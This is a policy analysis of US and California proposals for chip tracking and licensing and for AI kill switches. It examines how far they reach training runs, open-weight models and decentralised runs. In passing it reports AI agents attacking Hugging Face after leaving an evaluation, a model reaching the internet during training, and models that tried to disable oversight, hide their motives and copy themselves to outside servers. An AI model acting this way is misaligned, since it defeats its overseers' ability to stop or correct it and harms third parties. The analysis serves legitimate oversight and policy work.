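The United States has come close to requiring companies to track exported chips, mainly to keep the chips out of China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

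A proposed act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include it in the final defence bill. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

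Companies might be able to comply with the draft without any control in the chip. They could use inspections, their own declarations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The signals are the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found them the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

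The act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft forbids features that could disable chips without due process and leaves more invasive controls, such as slowing chips down, for later study. Democratic congressman Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, wants to go further. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027. His proposal is much closer to the RAND scheme.

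The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers, passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House. The bill would require the Commerce Department to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days and investigate credible reports within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The office of Mike Rounds, the bill's sponsor, said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. Rewards could prompt people to report chips whose owners had disabled tracking, and would work for chips of any age.

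Neither act would address Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the separate Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

### Nvidia and OpenAI on hardware controls

Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches and backdoors into chips in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, it has also treated location tracking as part of the same problem, because foreign customers who distrust its chips might buy elsewhere. Transformer points out that signal-delay checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

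Nvidia has since become more willing to track its chips. In December 2025 it announced optional software that could show customers which country their chips were in, and again ruled out a kill switch, Wccftech reported. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing.

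Trade associations had argued that companies should prove the technology worked on a global scale before Congress required it. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, called this a Catch-22 because the associations also opposed the deployment that would provide the proof.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The smallest site in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run would hold about as many. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and named no penalty for ignoring it, according to Voltgrid News and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

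It is unclear how well Fleet Intelligence would resist a dishonest owner. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses communication delays to judge location, but Nvidia's description mentions no such check. The software monitors older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but it can prove a chip's identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin designs. It can read data from a machine but not change the machine's settings, so Nvidia could not use it to stop a run.

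OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, instead called in 2025 for kill switches in computing clusters. A company could control the switch for its own clusters, which would avoid much of the worry about foreign governments and hostile outsiders. But unlike a licensing scheme, such a switch could not stop a run against the owner's wishes.

### Security and sovereignty objections

The main security objection is that criminals or hostile states could take over any mechanism that switches chips off. An attacker could stop licensed chips by keeping the licensing service offline for long enough. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could also issue licences for smuggled chips. In one design in the survey, the manufacturer hardwires the matching public key into the chip, so a theft could undermine the scheme on every chip already sold.

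This objection is much weaker against location checks, because an attacker who took over a landmark could not use it to stop a chip. According to the CSIS account, the Chip Security Act would also require the Commerce Secretary to ensure that tracking does not introduce exploitable weaknesses.

No lock on a chip will keep out every well-equipped state. The survey argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave signs, since nuclear inspectors also rely on evidence of interference and don't expect equipment to be unbreakable. This is sensible for chips in declared data centres, but it offers less protection against a hidden run, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can see that someone has opened it.

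The sovereignty objection is that whoever controls the licences could switch off another country's computing. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 overnight would have good reason to refuse chips that needed the US government's approval every month. On location checks, Brass and Aarne reply that owners would only be proving roughly where their chips were, without invasive monitoring. They add that better tracking could let the United States relax export bans on whole countries, which might make the checks attractive to honest buyers.

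The usual response to concerns about licences is to share control of them among several governments, much as several organisations might jointly renew credentials in a network like Agora. According to the survey, nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and remote disablement is politically speculative.

Countries that reject these terms may eventually be able to buy chips elsewhere. Hardware controls are feasible now because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but according to the survey, this may stop being true at about the time the controls are ready. Requiring licences too early could encourage other manufacturers to enter the market, while waiting would leave more chips in use that can run without one.

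## The AI Kill Switch Act and the runs it would not reach

Chip licences could stop a training run even if the authority did not know who was behind it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) relies instead on orders to companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before 3 January 2027, when pending bills lapse.

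The bill would give the government a clearer legal basis for switching off a commercial AI service than the Commerce Department had in June. It is doubtful whether the bill covers a model still in training, and it would not reach a run like Covenant-72B.

### What companies would have to be able to do

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to issue rules, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The rules would require each covered company to keep the technical ability to do four things:

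- stop inference with a covered model
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the model down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures. A company might slow the model's output, reduce its computing, disable one capability, or move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. For example, a hospital that used a new model to sort scans could switch back to last year's version.

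*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill establishes a graduated response. But the bill's text only requires the Secretary to *consider* milder measures, so the Secretary could issue rules without them. Any emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

### From incident to order

The emergency procedure would work like this:

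1. A "covered incident" occurs. The company has 15 days from learning of it to send the Secretary a report.
2. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that such an incident has occurred.
3. The Secretary orders the company to act, which can mean anything from restricting one account to shutting the model down.
4. The company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did), notifies users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
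5. The department verifies this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that waited the full 48 hours could be offline for a week before it got an answer. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

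A fifteen-day reporting deadline is long for an emergency. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. The Secretary could act sooner on information from someone else, such as the victim.

Preserving the weights gives investigators evidence but also lets the company restart the model. The bill does not mention deleting weights, set a time limit for an order or specify what a company must do before it may resume. It also does not stop a company from moving the freed chips to another model, as OpenAI did during its own slowdown.

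The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, the minimum for coverage. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue. The richest companies could afford to pay for a while, but the department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against them.

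### Whether the bill covers a training run

Three of the four required abilities concern a model in use. The fourth is to "shut down" the model, a term the bill does not define. It could mean withdrawing the model from service or ending all work on it, including training.

The narrower reading seems more natural. The phrase comes at the end of a list about inference and access, and the bill calls its system of milder measures a "deployment-corrections framework". Two provisions could support a wider reading. One of the milder measures is to change the computing allocated to a model, which could include computing for training. In an emergency, the Secretary may order proportionate action that "may include" the listed abilities, so the list may not be exhaustive. Developers can already stop training on their own clusters, so the dispute would be about whether the Secretary had the authority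 to make them.

The Act also may not cover a model that is still being trained, because a covered model must be an AI system "developed utilizing" computing that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If a developer has spent $60 million on a planned $200 million run, the model may not be covered yet, although its weights may already be useful.

The bill covers a company only if it operates such a system, makes it available to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill would not let a company qualify through a new model. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Anthropic might still qualify through an older model, and the duties would then apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include new models. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly,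 as covering only systems offered to third parties.

A startup with no earlier product would have no duties under either reading until the year after its sales reached $500 million. A developer that kept its model for its own use would never have duties. This omission is serious because a company could use a dangerous model to do research or attack others without selling access to it.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

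The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model escapes control, for example by pursuing an unintended goal, changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

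Only the second kind requires harm, but all four must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

This exclusion is reasonable because testers deliberately give models chances to resist shutdown, and companies might run fewer tests if every time a model succeeded counted as an emergency. But the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Since the bill does not define "other structured testing", a court might accept either argument.

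Congress could fix this by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. As drafted, the bill fits the September incident better, because the model that reached the internet was in a training run, which is not obviously a test.

Lieu's office also claimed that the bill addresses the problem that led to the June order. That is doubtful too. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, but the model caused no known damage and did not escape anyone's control. The government might argue that a model tricked into writing attack code is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Even then, the researchers were probably conducting structured testing. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) describes a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, but the bill requires the Secretary to find that an incident has already occurred.

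### Covenant-72B and the money tests

The computing for Covenant-72B cost far less than $100 million. Suppose each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and cost $2 an hour to rent:

1. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so it needed 4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 billion chip-seconds.
2. That is about 333,000 chip-hours.
3. At $2 each, they cost about $670,000.

The run would have had to be about 150 times as large to reach the bill's threshold. On the same assumptions, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶. Grok 4 would have cost about $690 million, well above the bill's threshold. Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download, would have cost about $53 million, so it might fall below the threshold unless the Secretary also counted failed runs and experiments.

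The runs that a dollar threshold covers also change with computing prices. If chips become cheaper, $100 million buys a larger run, which spares small developers but also exempts more capable models. The bill does not specify whether to use prices at the time of training or current prices. Under current prices, a model that cost $150 million to train would no longer be covered once cloud prices fell by a third.

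Even if Covenant-72B had cost enough, no single company would fit the definition. Covenant AI organised the run and published the weights, the peers did the computing, and Cloudflare stored the updates. None is known to have earned close to $500 million from the model. The bill combines a company's revenue with that of its affiliates, but only where one controls the other or someone controls both, so strangers who join the same network are not affiliates. Even the whole Bittensor network issued tokens worth only about $400 million a year at April's price, and they paid for many projects besides this one.

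Open-weight models can escape the bill in a similar way after training. If 40 hosting companies each earned $50 million a year from the same model, they would earn $2 billion together, but the bill would cover none of them. If the developer also ran a service large enough to be covered, it could switch off its own service but not the other 40.

The bill does not settle whether that would be enough. If a company must be able to stop all inference with its model, it can never publish the weights. If it only has to stop the inference it runs itself, it can comply while the model stays available everywhere else. The second reading is more practical, but it makes the duty much less useful for open models.

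### What the Secretary could change

The Secretary would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered model within 90 days and every year after that, considering the cost to small businesses, the model's capabilities and "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The Secretary could therefore, by rule, lower the revenue requirement, count the contributions to a shared run together, or cover hosts of a particular open model.

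A rule might name whoever runs the validator or stores the updates in a run like Covenant-72B, but the peers would still have their copies of the model. The organisation it named might argue in court that the rule went beyond what Congress had authorised. The bill exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, which could protect a volunteer network however large it became.

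The power to change definitions covers only these two terms. The Secretary could not use it to remove the exclusion for structured testing or add training to the meaning of "shut down". Congress would need to amend the bill to make those changes, and it could do so in a few words.

### SB 1047 and other shutdown rules

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, shows how a bill could cover training explicitly. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant they had to be able to stop training a covered model and stop running any copies or modified versions they controlled. They would not have been responsible for shutting down copies that other people had downloaded.

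This wording is better than the federal bill's on both disputed points, because it clearly covers an unfinished model and does not require the impossible of a company that has published its weights. It also leaves nobody responsible for stopping the downloaded copies. SB 1047 applied only above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so it would not have covered Covenant-72B either. Newsom objected in his veto message that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

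Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. A system is high-risk because of how people use it, for example to select job applicants or manage critical infrastructure. If an employer stops its recruitment software, the underlying model keeps running for everyone else, and any training continues.

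US Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the country and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The day before, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) had reported that senators did not expect any of the pending AI bills to advance.

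Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September, two days after Paul's objection. He signed an executive order that did not itself mandate a kill switch for the most advanced models but told state agencies to study doing so and report by 16 November. The agencies were also told to consider having an independent organisation regularly check that the switch worked, according to La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”* (2026). The federal bill has no such regular checks and provides for an audit only after a company has confirmed that it obeyed an order.

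The resulting report recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive sufficient measure and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. Developers could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to show that they could shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

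California's proposals would also require independent verification during training and let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An auditor checking a training run would at least know that it exists. But audits work much less well for a run without a central organiser than for large companies that submit to them.

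| Measure | Does it cover training? | Who decides on a stop? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| SB 1047's shutdown clause | Yes | Mainly the developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | No | The people overseeing the system | Law |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Probably not, since it concerns models for sale | The company | Blocked in the Senate in September |
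| California's 2026 recommendations | Verification does, but the scope of a shutdown is less clear | State officials | Newsom's administration has drafted legislation |

California may act before Congress does. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wants the legislature to pass his proposals within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also supports a state power to shut models down, so the plan could still go ahead if legislators miss the deadline.

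### The dispute over kill switches

The sponsors' best argument is what happened in June, when, Lieu writes, the government had to improvise with an export law that had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would at least establish in advance who decides, how a company can appeal, and what milder steps are possible, which is useful even if the definitions need work.

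Lieu also compares AI with trains, factories and power grids, which have emergency switches, and with cars and food, which regulators can recall. The comparison fits a model that runs only on its developer's machines. He mentions that owners can erase a stolen iPhone remotely, but this works because the phone still runs Apple's software. A downloaded model has no such connection to its developer.

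President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to keep advancing to stay ahead of China, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he called proposals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Competition with China is a real consideration, since an American order would not halt Chinese models. But Trump's Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the government never needs the power to halt AI models.

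Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answers that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers and enter riskier markets sooner. The argument is plausible for banks and hospitals, which need suppliers they can trust, but it depends on officials ordering shutdowns rarely and predictably.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that officials are more likely to misuse it. He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. The attack on Hugging Face supports his doubt about speed, because it was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.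 Supporters answer that an order could still prevent a second attack. His worry about minimum standards is less persuasive, since a company can do more than the law requires.

Paul objected to the proposal's breadth, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's bill, the thresholds would exempt most of them. But the bill also covers companies that build a qualifying model into their own systems, so a medical software company with $500 million in revenue from such a product might need a kill switch. It could probably comply by disconnecting the model. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

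Some sceptics doubt that a switch would work against the models for which it is most needed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. Supporters cite similar evidence for the bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, points to tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

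Both arguments are reasonable, because they concern different situations. A company can stop a model without the model's cooperation as long as every copy is on the company's machines. The bill would encourage companies to maintain that control and rehearse using it. Once a model has copied itself elsewhere, the company can no longer stop every copy, even if ordered to. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as grounds for an emergency order, but that order would go to the same company.

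People who release open weights or build decentralised networks create the same problem deliberately. Lieu's reply is that closed models are the priority. He told CNBC that the matter is urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). That is a good reason to start with large companies, since their models caused this year's known attacks and an order can reach them. That reason will weaken if open models become able to carry out the same attacks.
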